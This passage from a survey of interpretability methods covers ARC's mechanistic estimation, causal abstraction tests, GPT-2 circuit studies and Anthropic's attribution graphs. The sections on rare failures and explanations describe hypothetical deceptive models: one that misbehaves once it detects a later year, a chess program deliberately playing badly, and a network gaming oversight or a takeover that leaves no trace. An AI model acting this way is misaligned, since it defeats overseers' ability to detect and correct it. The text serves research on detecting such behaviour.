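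The researchers used this idea to build a network by hand that has all ten leave-one-out features and is right 99 percent of the time. But it needs 22 hidden neurons, and the researchers could not match most of the trained network's 16 neurons to any of them. Most of the 11 unexplained neurons are densely connected to the others. The descriptions of the five explained neurons are approximate, and nobody has worked out how the errors add up. The hand-built network also makes far fewer mistakes than the trained one, so it cannot explain why the trained network fails on 4.7 percent of sequences.

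| Parameters | Numbers read | Accuracy | Accuracy of the hand-built version | Best estimate from the weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 99.99% | 100% | Far cheaper than sampling |
| 32 | 3 | 98.5% | 99.99% | Roughly as efficient as sampling |
| 432 | 10 | 95.3% | 99% | None that is adequate |

The account of the five neurons would be a success by the standards of many interpretability studies. ARC considers it incomplete because it does not lead to a good estimate of how often the network is right.

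### The open challenge

ARC has challenged other researchers to estimate the 432-parameter network's accuracy from its weights as efficiently as sampling does. A single estimate could be right by luck, so the proposed test adds noise to the weights and averages the squared error of the estimates over many altered copies of the network.

The challenge still appears to be unmet. Paul Christiano, who announced his return as the centre's executive director in *Returning to ARC* (2026), told a commenter that explaining the AlgZoo networks "would be a huge milestone for us".

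The same commenter claimed to have computed the 432-parameter network's accuracy exactly, and reported 0.953019 both from the weights and from sampling. This perfect agreement is a reason for doubt, because with a million samples, chance alone usually changes the fourth decimal place, and making the sixth reliable would take more than a hundred billion. Both figures may have come from the same set of inputs, in which case the calculation is a form of sampling. The commenter kept the code private and did not report the comparison over altered copies that the challenge requires.

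### Wide networks with random weights

ARC's clearest success so far is with untrained networks. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) studied multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), which are plain stacks of fully connected layers, with random initial weights. Their program takes the weights of one such network and estimates its average output over normally distributed inputs, without running the network on any of them.

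A single neuron shows how this is possible. Suppose it adds 3 times one input to 4 times another and applies a ReLU, and the inputs are independent standard normals. The sum is normal with a standard deviation of √(3² + 4²) = 5. The neuron's average output is this standard deviation divided by √(2π), or about 2.

The next layer is harder because the ReLU has made its inputs non-normal. The inputs are also correlated, because the neurons that produced them share inputs. The program therefore tracks cumulants, a series of statistics that describe a distribution. First-order cumulants are averages, and second-order ones are variances and covariances. Those of third and higher order measure departure from a normal distribution, for which they are zero. The program calculates how each layer changes the cumulants up to a chosen order, then reads the average from the final cumulants. Tracking higher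 orders takes more computation but gives a smaller error if the network is wide enough.

Wu, Lecomte and colleagues proved that, for a fixed depth and a small enough error, their method takes less time than sampling by a factor proportional to the number of neurons per layer. The proof assumes polynomial activation functions, so the evidence for ReLUs comes from experiments. With 256 neurons per layer, the best versions outperformed sampling by a factor of around 1,000 for two hidden layers and 10 to 100 for four. With eight hidden layers, they began to fall behind sampling when they tracked fourth-order cumulants. These comparisons count arithmetic operations. The program often takes longer to run than sampling because the researchers have not optimised it for real hardware.

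Depth remains a problem even for random networks. In 2026 ARC and the contest platform AIcrowd invited the public to improve on the method. The first phase used networks 32 layers deep, and the best entries tended to be variations of sampling, according to AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live*. The organisers then made the networks four times as wide and half as deep to give cumulant methods a better chance.

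Training is a bigger obstacle because it can make particular high-order cumulants important, and the method ignores those. It works on wide random networks because the low-order cumulants matter most there. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* (2026) compares the result to part of the base case in a proof by induction. The inductive step would be a way to update the estimate after each step of training, perhaps with advice on which high-order cumulants to track, and ARC expects this to be much more difficult. The method also needs a formula for the distribution of inputs, which exists for random numbers but not for photographs or text. It doesn't extend to narrow networks either, so it doesn't help with the 432-parameter network, which is trained, narrow and recurrent.

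### Estimating failures too rare to sample

Measuring an accuracy of 95.3 percent by sampling takes little compute, so a mechanistic estimate has little practical value. ARC wants such estimates mainly for failures so rare that a test would probably miss them. If a network fails once in a billion runs, a test of a million runs will almost certainly show no failures, just as it would for a network that never fails.

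*Low probability estimation* (Hilton, 2025) gives the example of a deceptive model that behaves normally until it detects that the year is 2032. Such a failure can be extremely rare in testing and become common when conditions change. Ordinary training may never correct it, because training adjusts the weights only in response to examples that occur. ARC hopes eventually to train networks on probability estimates, which would penalise a dangerous event in proportion to its estimated probability even if it had never happened. In a first trial with small random networks, training on estimates worked but was slightly less efficient than ordinary training.

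ARC also describes how knowing a network's structure could make rare failures measurable. Suppose a catastrophe requires three conditions at once, each with a probability of one in a million, and we know from the network's structure that they are independent. The probability of catastrophe is then 10⁻¹⁸. It would take about 10¹⁸ runs to estimate this probability directly by sampling, but only about three million to estimate the probabilities of the three conditions separately.

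The example depends heavily on the three conditions being independent. If they always occurred together, the probability would be one in a million, which is a trillion times higher. Whether they occur together may depend on the inputs the network receives as well as on the network itself, and analyzing the weights alone cannot settle that.

Wu, Lecomte and colleagues tested their program on rare events in random networks by estimating how often an activation in the last hidden layer exceeds a high threshold. Using about as much computation as 5,695 sample runs, the program estimated probabilities of around 1 in 570,000 with a relative error below 30 percent. Sampling with the same amount of computation would nearly always give an estimate of zero. The program outperformed the other methods they tried until the probabilities were almost 100 times lower.

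### Explanations written for an algorithm

ARC's researchers worked through the 10-parameter network by hand, but they regard this kind of analysis as a warm-up. They expect most networks to contain structure too complex for people to understand. They use "explanation" to mean a mathematical object that serves as input to the estimator. It could be as large as the network and, they write, "may be as incomprehensible to a human as the neural net". ARC considers its approach ambitious and mechanistic, but accepts that perhaps it shouldn't be called interpretability.

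An overseer would use such an explanation by asking the estimator for numbers. Christiano discusses a chess program that sometimes chooses to play badly. The estimator should give a lower probability of winning for games in which the program holds back, though it would never state that the program isn't trying. Similarly, an overseer could ask how likely an investigation of some incident would be to find something badly wrong, and treat a sudden rise in that probability as a warning.

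One objection is that people then have to trust the estimator, because they can question a short program or a description of five neurons, but not an explanation with billions of terms. A bad explanation can only weaken a compact proof, but it can make a mechanistic estimate too high or too low. The matching sampling principle does not require the estimator to check that the explanation is true.

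One of Christiano's commenters asks why a network that learns to game behavioural tests would not also learn to game the explanation. Christiano replies that a deceptive network can control how it behaves in training, but a mechanistic estimate also depends on the computation behind that behaviour, including what the network would do in other situations. He would test any proposed algorithm against a network trying to deceive it. The method does not exist yet, and Christiano gives ARC about a 10 percent chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI makes the researchers' work obsolete. He also concedes that the estimator could miss a takeover that would leave no trace an investigation could find.

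People rely on calculations they can't follow line by line if a theorem or a record of success supports them. A theorem bounds the expected error of sampling for any network. The corresponding theorem for mechanistic estimates covers only wide random networks and holds on average over their weights. Mechanistic estimates can build a record of success for fairly rare events, since Wu, Lecomte and colleagues could compare theirs with 17 billion sample runs. Nobody can make that comparison for a failure with a probability of 10⁻¹⁸, so an overseer would have to assume that an estimator accurate for one-in-a-million events is still accurate for events a trillion times rarer.

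## Matching a network to an algorithm by swapping activations

Causal abstraction starts with an algorithm short enough for a person to follow and tests whether a network carries it out, whereas ARC's researchers accept explanations that nobody can read. The algorithm explains the network if changing one of the algorithm's variables has the same effect on the answer as changing the matching activations in the network. In Ayonrinde and Jaburi's terms, this is a test of explanatory faithfulness, because the intermediate steps must match as well as the answers.

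### Interchange interventions

*Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the method with a network that adds three whole numbers a, b and c, each from 0 to 9. One hypothesis is that the network first computes a + b, stores the result somewhere in its activations, and then adds c. To test this, a researcher runs the network on a base input, (1, 2, 3), and a source input, (4, 5, 6). In the algorithm, replacing the base's stored sum of 3 with the source's 9 gives 9 + 3 = 12. In the network, the researcher performs the same swap, called an interchange intervention, by copying the activations at the supposed location from the source run into the base run and letting the remaining layers finish. An answer of 12 fits the hypothesis. An answer of 6 would mean the location had no effect, and 15 would mean it held everything the answer depends on.

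A single match is weak evidence because other hypotheses can predict the same output. If the location held b + c instead, the swap would give 1 + 11, which is also 12, and if it held a + c, the swap would give 2 + 10. The source (4, 6, 9) distinguishes the three hypotheses, since the swap would give 13 for a + b, 16 for b + c and 15 for a + c. Geiger, Lu and colleagues therefore require a match for every pair of base and source inputs, which means a million pairs for 1,000 possible inputs.

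Researchers usually test a sample of swaps and report the interchange intervention accuracy. This is the percentage of swaps after which the network gives the answer that the algorithm predicts.

The older alternative was a probe, a small model trained to read a value such as a + b from the activations. A probe can succeed even if the network never uses the value it reads. A swap gives stronger evidence because the network's answer has to change in the predicted way.

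Geiger, Lu and colleagues also tried the method on networks that judge whether one sentence implies or contradicts another, using sentences with several words such as "every", "some" and "not". A network based on the language model BERT got 88 percent of a hard test right, and swapping activations showed that it partly followed an algorithm from natural logic. A simpler recurrent network got 46 percent right and showed no sign of that algorithm.

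### The map from activations to variables

Swapping a variable requires knowing where the network stores it, and it may be spread across several neurons. Suppose the adder has two neurons, one holding (a + b) + c and the other (a + b) − c, and outputs the value of the first. The neurons hold 6 and 0 on the base input (1, 2, 3), and 15 and 3 on the source input (4, 5, 6). Swapping a + b from the source into the base should give 9 + 3 = 12. But swapping the first neuron gives 15, and swapping the second leaves the answer at 6, even though the network does hold a + b, as half the sum of the two neurons.

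Changing coordinates isolates the sum a + b. The first new coordinate is half the sum of the two neurons, which equals a + b, and the second is half their difference, which equals c. In these coordinates, the base is (3, 3) and the source is (9, 6). Replacing the base's first coordinate with the source's gives (9, 3), which converts back to neuron values of 12 and 6, so the network outputs 12. The conversion into new coordinates and back is called an alignment map. This one is a rotation of the axes, apart from scale and sign.

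Distributed alignment search, the method from *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023), keeps the network's weights fixed and trains such a rotation until swaps produce the answers that the algorithm predicts. The researcher then measures the score on pairs that the search did not use. *A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs* (2026) states the usual interpretation, that a high score means the network faithfully implements the hypothesized algorithm.

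A network can fail this test. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) searched two versions of a language model for the digit carried from one column to the next in four-digit arithmetic. After training on 1,024 pairs of problems, the best swaps gave the predicted answer for 1 of 64 new pairs in one version and 8 of 64 in the other.

### The non-linear representation dilemma

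The definition of causal abstraction doesn't require the map to be a rotation. Any reversible map will do, however complicated. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that with this freedom every algorithm for a task matches every network that satisfies five assumptions:

- The possible inputs are countable, as texts and digital images are.
- Different inputs produce different activations at every layer.
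- At every layer, some setting of the activations leads to each possible answer.
- The network is large enough to give each of the algorithm's variables its own neuron, in the right order, with a spare neuron in every layer.
- The network solves the task.

These conditions are mild. Sutter and colleagues prove that transformers with random weights almost surely satisfy the second, if their numbers have unlimited precision. The third can fail in language models with large vocabularies, though earlier work suggests this is rare in practice.

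The adder shows how the proof works. The map can give each of the 1,000 inputs a code number and write that code into both new coordinates, so that (1, 2, 3) becomes (123, 123) and (4, 5, 6) becomes (456, 456). Swapping the first coordinate gives (456, 123). No ordinary input produces this combination, so the map can convert it back into activations that make the network answer 12. For a rival algorithm that stores only a, the swap should give 4 + 2 + 3 = 9, and a different map can convert the same combination into activations that make the network answer 9. Each map is a look-up table of the right answers, so the network passes the test for both algorithms whatever steps it takes.

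Sutter and colleagues then tested whether reversible neural networks can be trained to act as such maps. In one task, a small network receives four groups of numbers and has to judge whether the first two groups are equal, whether the last two are equal, and whether those two judgements agree. With rotations, the score for this algorithm fell sharply at the third layer, which suggested that the variables were harder to find there. With a non-linear map, the score was nearly perfect at every layer. The most complex map scored over 80 percent even for a network with random weights, compared with about 50 percent for guessing.

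The other task was to identify the indirect object of a sentence. After "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", the right continuation is "Juana". The proposed algorithm chooses the answer by checking whether the names come in the order ABAB or ABBA. Sutter and colleagues tested Pythia language models of four sizes. Only the two larger models learned the task in training, but the non-linear map scored 100 percent on all four when their weights were still random.

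These results go further than the theorem, which assumes that the network can do the task. A network with random weights still gives wrong answers on ordinary inputs, because converting unaltered activations into new coordinates and back changes nothing. Only a swap creates a new combination, which the map can turn into activations that give the right answer. The map has learned the task, but its success is counted as evidence about the network. The dilemma is that a restricted map may miss variables that the network stores in a complicated way, while an unrestricted one will find any variable in any network.

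### Restricting the map

One reply is to allow only rotations or other linear maps. The Pythia results give this some support. As the 410-million-parameter model trained, the rotation's score rose roughly in step with the model's accuracy, while an eight-layer non-linear map scored nearly 100 percent throughout. But rotations sometimes scored higher than the model's accuracy, so even they may supply part of the answer themselves.

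The restriction also assumes that networks store variables linearly, which some do not. For example, small recurrent networks trained to repeat a sequence can use a vector's direction to record which symbol occurred and the vector's length to record where it occurred. In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) know of no pretrained language model that stores a causal variable non-linearly. This is weak evidence that such models store variables linearly, because the paper also lists over a dozen studies of them that assumed linear storage from the start. When a rotation fails, as it did for the carried digit, the researcher can't tell whether the variable is absent or stored in a form that rotations miss.

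*Causal Mechanism Reduction* (2026) is stricter. It fixes the map before the test by choosing a set of activations and using them unchanged. Because the map isn't learned, it can't memorise answers. But a method like this would miss a + b in the two-neuron adder, because neither neuron holds the sum.

### Testing the map on new inputs

Another reply is to keep flexible maps but require them to work on inputs unlike their training inputs. If the researcher withholds from training every input to the adder that contains a 7, a look-up table has no entries for those inputs, but the rotation works on them unchanged.

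Sutter and colleagues ran a test of this kind with the 410-million-parameter Pythia model, using one set of names to train the map and a different set to evaluate it. With random weights, even complex maps no longer worked. With trained weights, the non-linear map still scored 100 percent and the rotation did reasonably well. This is the best evidence for any of the replies. But in the main experiment, random networks passed on new test sentences because the map had been trained on the same names. The result therefore depends on what the researcher thinks to withhold from training. The test with new names also only distinguished a trained network from a random one, which is easier than deciding which of two algorithms a trained network uses.

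Geiger, Harding and Icard accept the theorem and keep the loose definition. They compare the theorem to arguments by the philosophers Hilary Putnam and John Searle that, on a naive definition, almost any physical object carries out almost any computation. They think a network may implement an algorithm in this minimal sense even if the algorithm isn't a good explanation, because a good explanation should predict what the network will do in new situations. They cite a study that located variables with linear maps and used them to predict how models would handle variants of a task. For example, a model's algorithm for checking whether a price lies between two limits should still work when the price is in Turkish lira.

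They also argue that the maps in the theorem are very hard to learn in practice. That was true of one algorithm, which stores the first group of numbers in the equality task. Its score stayed near 50 percent with every kind of map, except that a non-linear map exceeded 99 percent on the 1,000 examples it had trained on. But training found nearly perfect maps for the algorithms that store whether groups are equal and for the one that checks the order of names.

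### Counting the map's complexity

A third reply is to penalize an explanation for the complexity of its map. A look-up table for the adder may need up to a million entries, while a rotation of two coordinates needs one angle. Sutter and colleagues found that the maps needed for Pythia became simpler during training. The eight-layer map worked from the beginning, but maps of one or two layers reached 100 percent only later. The simplest map that works may therefore reveal something about the network that the score alone does not.

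Nobody has a principled way to decide how much to penalize a map for its complexity, so it is unclear whether a two-layer map that scores 99 percent is better evidence than a rotation that scores 90. Researchers had the same argument about how complex a probe should be and, according to Sutter and colleagues, never settled it. *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (2026) defines an explanation's total description length as the length needed to describe how the model breaks into parts plus the length needed to interpret each part. The first length depends only on the model, but the second depends on the interpreter, so two careful people could still reach different totals.

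The replies work better together than alone. *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems* (2026) accepts that a consistency score can't rule out a map designed just to pass the test, and combines three partial safeguards. It gives each variable a separate group of activations, penalises maps that hide a real causal influence, and changes several variables at once to catch interactions that single swaps miss.

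### Causal scrubbing

In an interchange intervention, the researcher changes a variable and checks that the answer changes as predicted. Causal scrubbing, which Chan and colleagues introduced in 2022, instead tests whether the answer stays the same when every variable keeps its value. The researcher starts with a hypothesis about which activations matter and what each one represents, then replaces each activation with one from another input that, according to the hypothesis, should make no difference.

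Suppose the hypothesis about the adder is that one location holds a + b, another holds c, and no other activations matter. For the input (1, 2, 3), the researcher can take the first location's activations from (0, 3, 8), where a + b is also 3, and the second location's from (7, 7, 3), where c is also 3. All other activations come from random inputs. If the hypothesis is right, the network should still answer 6. The researcher repeats this for many inputs and measures how much of the network's performance remains.

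Scrubbing is better at exposing hypotheses that leave something out than ones that include too much. For example, if the network also used b separately, the swap from (0, 3, 8) would change the answer. But under the hypothesis that the first location holds a and b separately, replacements could come only from inputs with the same a and b, and the adder would pass that test even though it keeps only the sum. In the extreme case, a hypothesis that everything matters allows no replacements and passes automatically. A scrubbing score therefore needs an accompanying measure of how specific the hypothesis was. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) treats scrubbing, ablation and activation swaps within a single theory.

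### The indirect-object circuit in GPT-2

Much of the work on testing circuits has used one example from GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model with 144 attention heads. If a text mentions that John and Mary went to a store and then breaks off at "John gave the drink to", GPT-2 adds "Mary". In 2022 Wang and colleagues described a circuit of 26 heads for this task. Some detect that John occurs twice, others direct attention away from John, and "name mover" heads copy the remaining name to the output. When the researchers ablated the name movers, backup heads that had been almost inactive took over.

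To score a circuit's faithfulness, a researcher ablates everything outside it and measures how much of the model's preference for Mary over John remains. If the full model scores Mary 4 points above John and the circuit alone scores her 3 points above, the faithfulness is 75 percent. The result depends on what replaces the ablated activations. An average over similar sentences removes the particular names but keeps what the sentences share, such as the fact that a name comes next. Zeros remove this shared information too, so a circuit that relies on it can score well with averages and badly with zeros. Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, note that most published circuits fail to reproduce the model's behaviour when the rest of the network is set to zero.

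In 2024, Miller and colleagues found that seemingly insignificant choices of this kind strongly affected faithfulness scores. They concluded that a score reflects the researcher's methods as well as the circuit.

*Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026) traced the effect through to the statement an auditor would read. The European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to document the general logic of their algorithms, and this documentation could include a circuit. Mahale searched GPT-2 small for the indirect-object circuit under 15,840 combinations of published settings, including the search method, type of ablation, replacement text and faithfulness metric. Slightly under half of the combinations, 7,561, produced a circuit. A fixed program turned each circuit into a short statement of its size and whether it lay mainly in early, middle or late layers. The table shows how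 often two combinations led to different statements.

| What the two analyses have in common | Pairs with different statements |
|---|---|
| Only the model and the task | 73% |
| Type of ablation | 70% |
| Faithfulness metric | 59% |
| Circuit size, with size left out of the statement | 27% |

Much of the disagreement is about circuit size, which matters less to an overseer than where the computation happens. The remaining 27 percent of pairs disagree about whether the behaviour comes from early, middle or late layers, which is more serious. Random circuits of the same sizes disagreed 38 percent of the time, so the searches find something real, but not much more consistently than chance. The study covers one small model and one task, and nobody knows whether larger models would give more stable results.

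Part of the instability comes from how the searches work. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) points out that a search for a small circuit has to estimate each connection's importance, average over a limited set of examples and apply a cut-off. If the cut-off is 0.50, a connection is added to the circuit when its average moves from 0.49 to 0.51. *Certified Circuits* (2026) reports that replacing examples with equivalent ones can substantially change the circuit. It offers a method that guarantees the same circuit under limited changes to the examples, although other circuits could also pass the same test.

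### Where the benchmarks stand

*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and Wiegreffe, 2025) is a benchmark that compares methods for finding circuits and methods for locating variables, using four tasks and five models. The circuit-finding methods that did best either estimate each connection's effect or train switches that turn connections on and off. Distributed alignment search did best at locating variables, while the learned features of sparse autoencoders did no better than raw neurons.

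MIB was also the basis of a public contest, described in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025). Entrants in the circuit track submitted either circuits of several sizes or an importance score for every component. The organisers plotted faithfulness against circuit size and measured the area under the curve, so the result did not depend on a single arbitrary size. In the variable track, entries that used non-linear functions in training improved substantially on earlier results.

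The work of Sutter and colleagues makes that improvement hard to interpret. The new methods may have found variables that rotations miss, or their maps may have computed some of the answers themselves. Running the same methods on networks with random weights, and on new kinds of input, would help show how much each explanation contributes. Chen and colleagues object to the circuit track as well. Rewarding the smallest circuit that works assumes that shrinking a circuit leads towards one essential core, and their experiments suggest that no such core exists.

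### Several circuits for one task

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) gives a small example of why an explanation may not be unique. A network has one input, 0 or 1. Two internal nodes, A and B, each copy it, and the output is 1 if either node is 1. Setting B to 0 leaves the output correct, so A alone is a perfect circuit, and by the same test so is B. The two circuits are the same size, so preferring the smaller one doesn't decide between them, but intervening on each node in turn shows that neither is complete. With an input of 1, setting A to 0 should change the output if A is the whole explanation, and setting B to 0 should change it if B is. The network outputs 1 both times, because the other node still copies the input. Only the circuit that contains both nodes predicts both results.

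Chen and colleagues found a set of connections in GPT-2 that performs the indirect-object task, then searched again with a penalty for reusing any of them. The two sets had 1,158 and 1,289 connections out of about 32,500 and shared only 96, though two random sets of those sizes would share about 46. With either set intact and all other connections set to zero, GPT-2 gave the right name every time. Repeating the search produced 20 good circuits with less and less in common, and one circuit had only three connections. The search still found good circuits after excluding any one of those three, so none of them was essential.

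Chen and colleagues' figures leave room to doubt their conclusion that several mechanisms work side by side in normal operation. When they removed the first set and kept everything else, accuracy fell to 46 percent, although 1,193 of the second set's 1,289 connections remained. Either the 96 shared connections matter a great deal, or the second set works only when the rest of the network is switched off. A search over 32,500 switches may also put together a route that the network does not normally use, much as a flexible map can supply answers that the network does not compute.

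Other evidence does not depend on that kind of search. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) describes work that listed every valid explanation of small networks trained on simple logical functions. A single network could have several error-free circuits, a single circuit could have several interpretations, and several algorithms could pass the swap test on the same network. The paper also cites a study of the 7-billion-parameter Llama-2 model in which parallel pathways produced the same answer at the same time.

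Different circuits can still carry out the same computation. Bayat Makou and colleagues found cases of this when they varied the inputs for a fixed task. Mahale tested whether this was true of the GPT-2 circuits and found almost no agreement in their behaviour, with a score of 0.015 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, test whether two networks work in the same way without choosing an explanation of either. They alter parts of each network that don't affect the task to produce many variants with the same algorithm, then check whether the activations of one network's variants resemble each other more than they resemble the other network's. They calibrated the method on 600 transformers built to check whether ten numbers are a rearrangement of 1 to 10. The average similarity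 was 0.43 among networks that sort the numbers, and 0.01 between those networks and ones that look for duplicates. On the indirect-object task, the average was 0.73 within the GPT-2 family, 0.92 within the Pythia family and 0.13 between the two. An explanation of how GPT-2 finds the right name may therefore be wrong for Pythia, even though both give the same answers.

### When an overseer receives one circuit

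Suppose a bank's network has one circuit that bases decisions on income and savings, and another that reaches the same decisions from the applicant's district. The bank gives an auditor the first circuit, with a faithfulness score of 100 percent. The score is correct, but it shows only that this circuit is enough to produce the decisions for the tested applicants under one kind of ablation, not that the district plays no part. If the auditor asks the bank to disable the circuit, the decisions may stay the same, as the network's output did when Wang and colleagues ablated the name movers.

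The bank may not have hidden anything, since an honest search can stop at the first circuit that passes. But a provider that ran many searches could also file whichever result sounded best. Mahale proposes that a provider file a circuit-based statement only if a large enough share of the defensible settings leads to it, and tests thresholds of 80, 90 and 95 percent. For GPT-2, 41 percent of the settings that gave a circuit led to the most common statement, which placed the behaviour in early layers, and 28 percent led to the next most common, which placed it in late layers.

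An auditor can ask for the ablation method, the examples used, and a second circuit search that penalises overlap with the first circuit. A more direct test is to swap the activations that encode the district while holding income and savings fixed. If decisions change, the district matters, even if the filed circuit omits it. If they don't, the auditor should repeat the swap with the income circuit disabled, because a second route may affect the answer only when the first is disabled.

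## Attribution graphs for a large language model

An attribution graph is a diagram of the steps by which a language model produces one token of its answer to one prompt. Researchers can use attribution graphs to look for mechanisms nobody has thought of, because the method doesn't require them to propose an algorithm first, as testing a network by swapping activations does. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) developed the method at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and described it in *Circuit Tracing*. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) applied it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model released in October 2024.

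### Learned features in place of neurons

Each layer of a transformer has attention heads and an MLP, whose neurons process each token separately. Many neurons appear to respond to unrelated things, which would make a diagram of neurons hard to interpret. One neuron in InceptionV1, an early image classifier, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic. The leading explanation has been superposition, the idea that a network with more concepts than neurons spreads each concept over many neurons, so each neuron helps represent several concepts.

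Researchers train a second network to separate the concepts. A sparse autoencoder breaks the activations at one point in a model into a few features from a very large learned dictionary, but it doesn't show how the model computed those activations. A transcoder learns to predict an MLP's output from its input, also with only a few features active at a time, so it can replace the MLP.

Ameisen and colleagues use a cross-layer transcoder, in which each learned feature takes its input at one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. The feature's activation is

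a = JumpReLU(w · x),

where x is the list of numbers the model holds for the token at that layer, w is a list of learned weights, and JumpReLU keeps values above a threshold and sets the rest to zero. Training reduces the squared error of the predicted MLP outputs and penalises the transcoder for using many features at once.

The largest transcoder for Haiku has 30 million features, with an average of 235 active per token. Its predictions have an error of 21.7 percent. Ameisen and colleagues made most of their measurements on a smaller research model with 18 layers. The largest transcoder for that model has 10 million features, with 88 active per token and an error of 11.5 percent.

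Replacing every MLP with the transcoder gives a replacement model. For the 18-layer model, the replacement's most likely next token matched the original's on 50 percent of test prompts. The test excluded easy cases by using only prompts that the original got right with less than 80 percent confidence. Even so, the replacement model would fall short of the 90 percent threshold that Huang and colleagues set for their extracted programs. The match may be worse for Haiku, whose transcoder has nearly twice the error.

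### Error nodes and frozen attention

Ameisen and colleagues therefore build a more exact version, the local replacement model, for each prompt. They run the original model on the prompt and record the difference between each MLP's real output and the transcoder's prediction. They add this difference back as a fixed quantity, the error node. They also freeze the divisors used in layer normalisation and the attention patterns, which are the proportions in which each head mixes information from different tokens.

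With these corrections, the local replacement model produces exactly the same output as the original model on that prompt. This match is not evidence of faithfulness, because the error nodes guarantee it no matter how bad the transcoder is.

Freezing makes the influences easy to calculate, because the features' thresholds are now the only non-linear part. The direct influence of feature s on feature t is

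A(s→t) = a(s) × w(s→t),

where a(s) is the activation of s, and w(s→t) adds up every route from s to t that doesn't pass through another feature. The influences on a feature sum to its total input before the threshold.

Suppose a feature that makes the model output "Austin" receives input from three sources. A "Texas" feature with activation 2 and weight 0.6 contributes 1.2, a "say a capital" feature with activation 1 and weight 0.5 contributes 0.5, and an error node contributes 0.3. The total is 2, so 60 percent comes from "Texas", 25 percent from "say a capital" and 15 percent from the error node, which nobody can interpret. A program repeats this calculation for every active feature and every likely output token, and the results form the graph.

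### From Dallas to Austin

Given "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", Haiku answers "Austin". It could have memorised the link between Dallas and Austin, or it could have identified the state and then its capital. Lindsey and colleagues computed the graph, examined the features and grouped similar ones. In the graph, the "Dallas" group activates the "Texas" group, and the "capital" group activates "say a capital". "Texas" and "say a capital" then both contribute to "say Austin". The graph also has a direct connection from "Dallas" to "Austin".

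The graph describes the replacement model, so the researchers tested it by changing activations in Haiku itself. Suppressing the "Dallas" features weakened the "Texas" and "say Austin" features but hardly changed "say a capital", and Haiku named other state capitals. Suppressing the "capital" features weakened "say a capital" and left "Texas" largely unchanged.

Lindsey and colleagues then ran a similar prompt about Oakland to find features for California. Back in the Dallas prompt, they suppressed the "Texas" features and activated the "California" ones, and Haiku answered "Sacramento". This resembles an interchange intervention, except that the researchers chose how strongly to activate the new features. When they substituted places that were not US states, they had to activate the new features more strongly to change the answer. The Sacramento result is the best evidence for the two-step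 account, because a memorised link from Dallas to Austin could not have produced it. They conclude that Haiku computes the answer in two steps, alongside a shortcut.

### How well the graphs predict interventions

Every path of influence traced backwards from the output ends at either a word of the prompt or an error node. In the invented example, 15 percent of the influence on "say Austin" comes directly from an error node. Another 60 percent comes from "Texas", and if "Texas" gets a fifth of its own input from another error node, that adds 12 percent, for a total of 27 percent. The replacement score is the share that traces back to the prompt, here 0.73. The completeness score is more lenient. It averages the share of each node's direct input that doesn't come from error nodes, giving more weight to nodes with more influence on the output.

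Ameisen and colleagues present one graph as representative. In it, the 18-layer model completes "Examiner interviews are available via" with "telephone". The graph's completeness score was 0.80 and its replacement score was 0.61, so about 39 percent of the influence on the answer began in error nodes.

They also ablated every feature in the graphs for 20 prompts and compared the effects on other features with the influences shown in the graphs. The rank correlation was 0.72, where 1 would mean that the graphs ranked the effects by size perfectly. A harder test applied the same change to the original model and the local replacement model and compared the effects in later layers. One layer later, the effects pointed in similar directions (a similarity of about 0.8 out of 1). The discrepancies grew with each layer, and the predicted sizes of the effects could become badly wrong. Larger transcoders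 did slightly worse on this test, although they reproduced the MLPs' outputs better.

Haiku's addition of 36 and 59 shows that a graph can be right about a mechanism and still give imprecise predictions. In the graph, one path computes the last digit and another the approximate size of the sum. When the researchers suppressed the features for the 6 in 36, Haiku answered 98. The last digit seems to have come from 9 + 9, while the tens digit stayed the same. By that reasoning, suppressing the features for the 9 in 59 should have given 92, from 6 + 6, but Haiku answered 91.

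Some of the agreement between graphs and interventions is automatic, because Lindsey and colleagues held MLP outputs fixed up to a chosen layer, so any direct effect the graph predicts before that layer must appear. They usually chose the layer that produced the largest effect, and they often had to push features to negative values because setting them to zero changed too little. They therefore gave most weight to changes in the model's answer. They also fixed their labels and groups before running the interventions, so they could not adjust the explanation to fit the results.

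Lindsey and colleagues estimate that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, though this is an impression rather than a measurement. The published examples all come from that quarter. Even in those cases, they say, they found only a small fraction of the mechanisms involved.

### Pruning and grouping by hand

A full graph can have millions of connections even for a short prompt, so a program prunes it. The program first ranks the nodes by their total influence on the output and keeps the highest-ranked ones that together account for 80 percent of that influence. It then keeps the connections that carry 98 percent of the remaining influence. Pruning typically cuts the number of nodes to a tenth and the number of connections to a five-hundredth. The table shows how different node thresholds affect the graph for one prompt, in which the model has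 to complete an acronym. Completeness here counts removed nodes as errors.

| Influence kept | Nodes | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 236 | 0.87 |
| 90% | 137 | 0.83 |
| 80% (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 70% | 27 | 0.58 |

Reducing the number of nodes from 236 to 137 lowers completeness by only 4 points. Removing the next 82 nodes lowers it by 13 points, and removing another 28 lowers it by 12.

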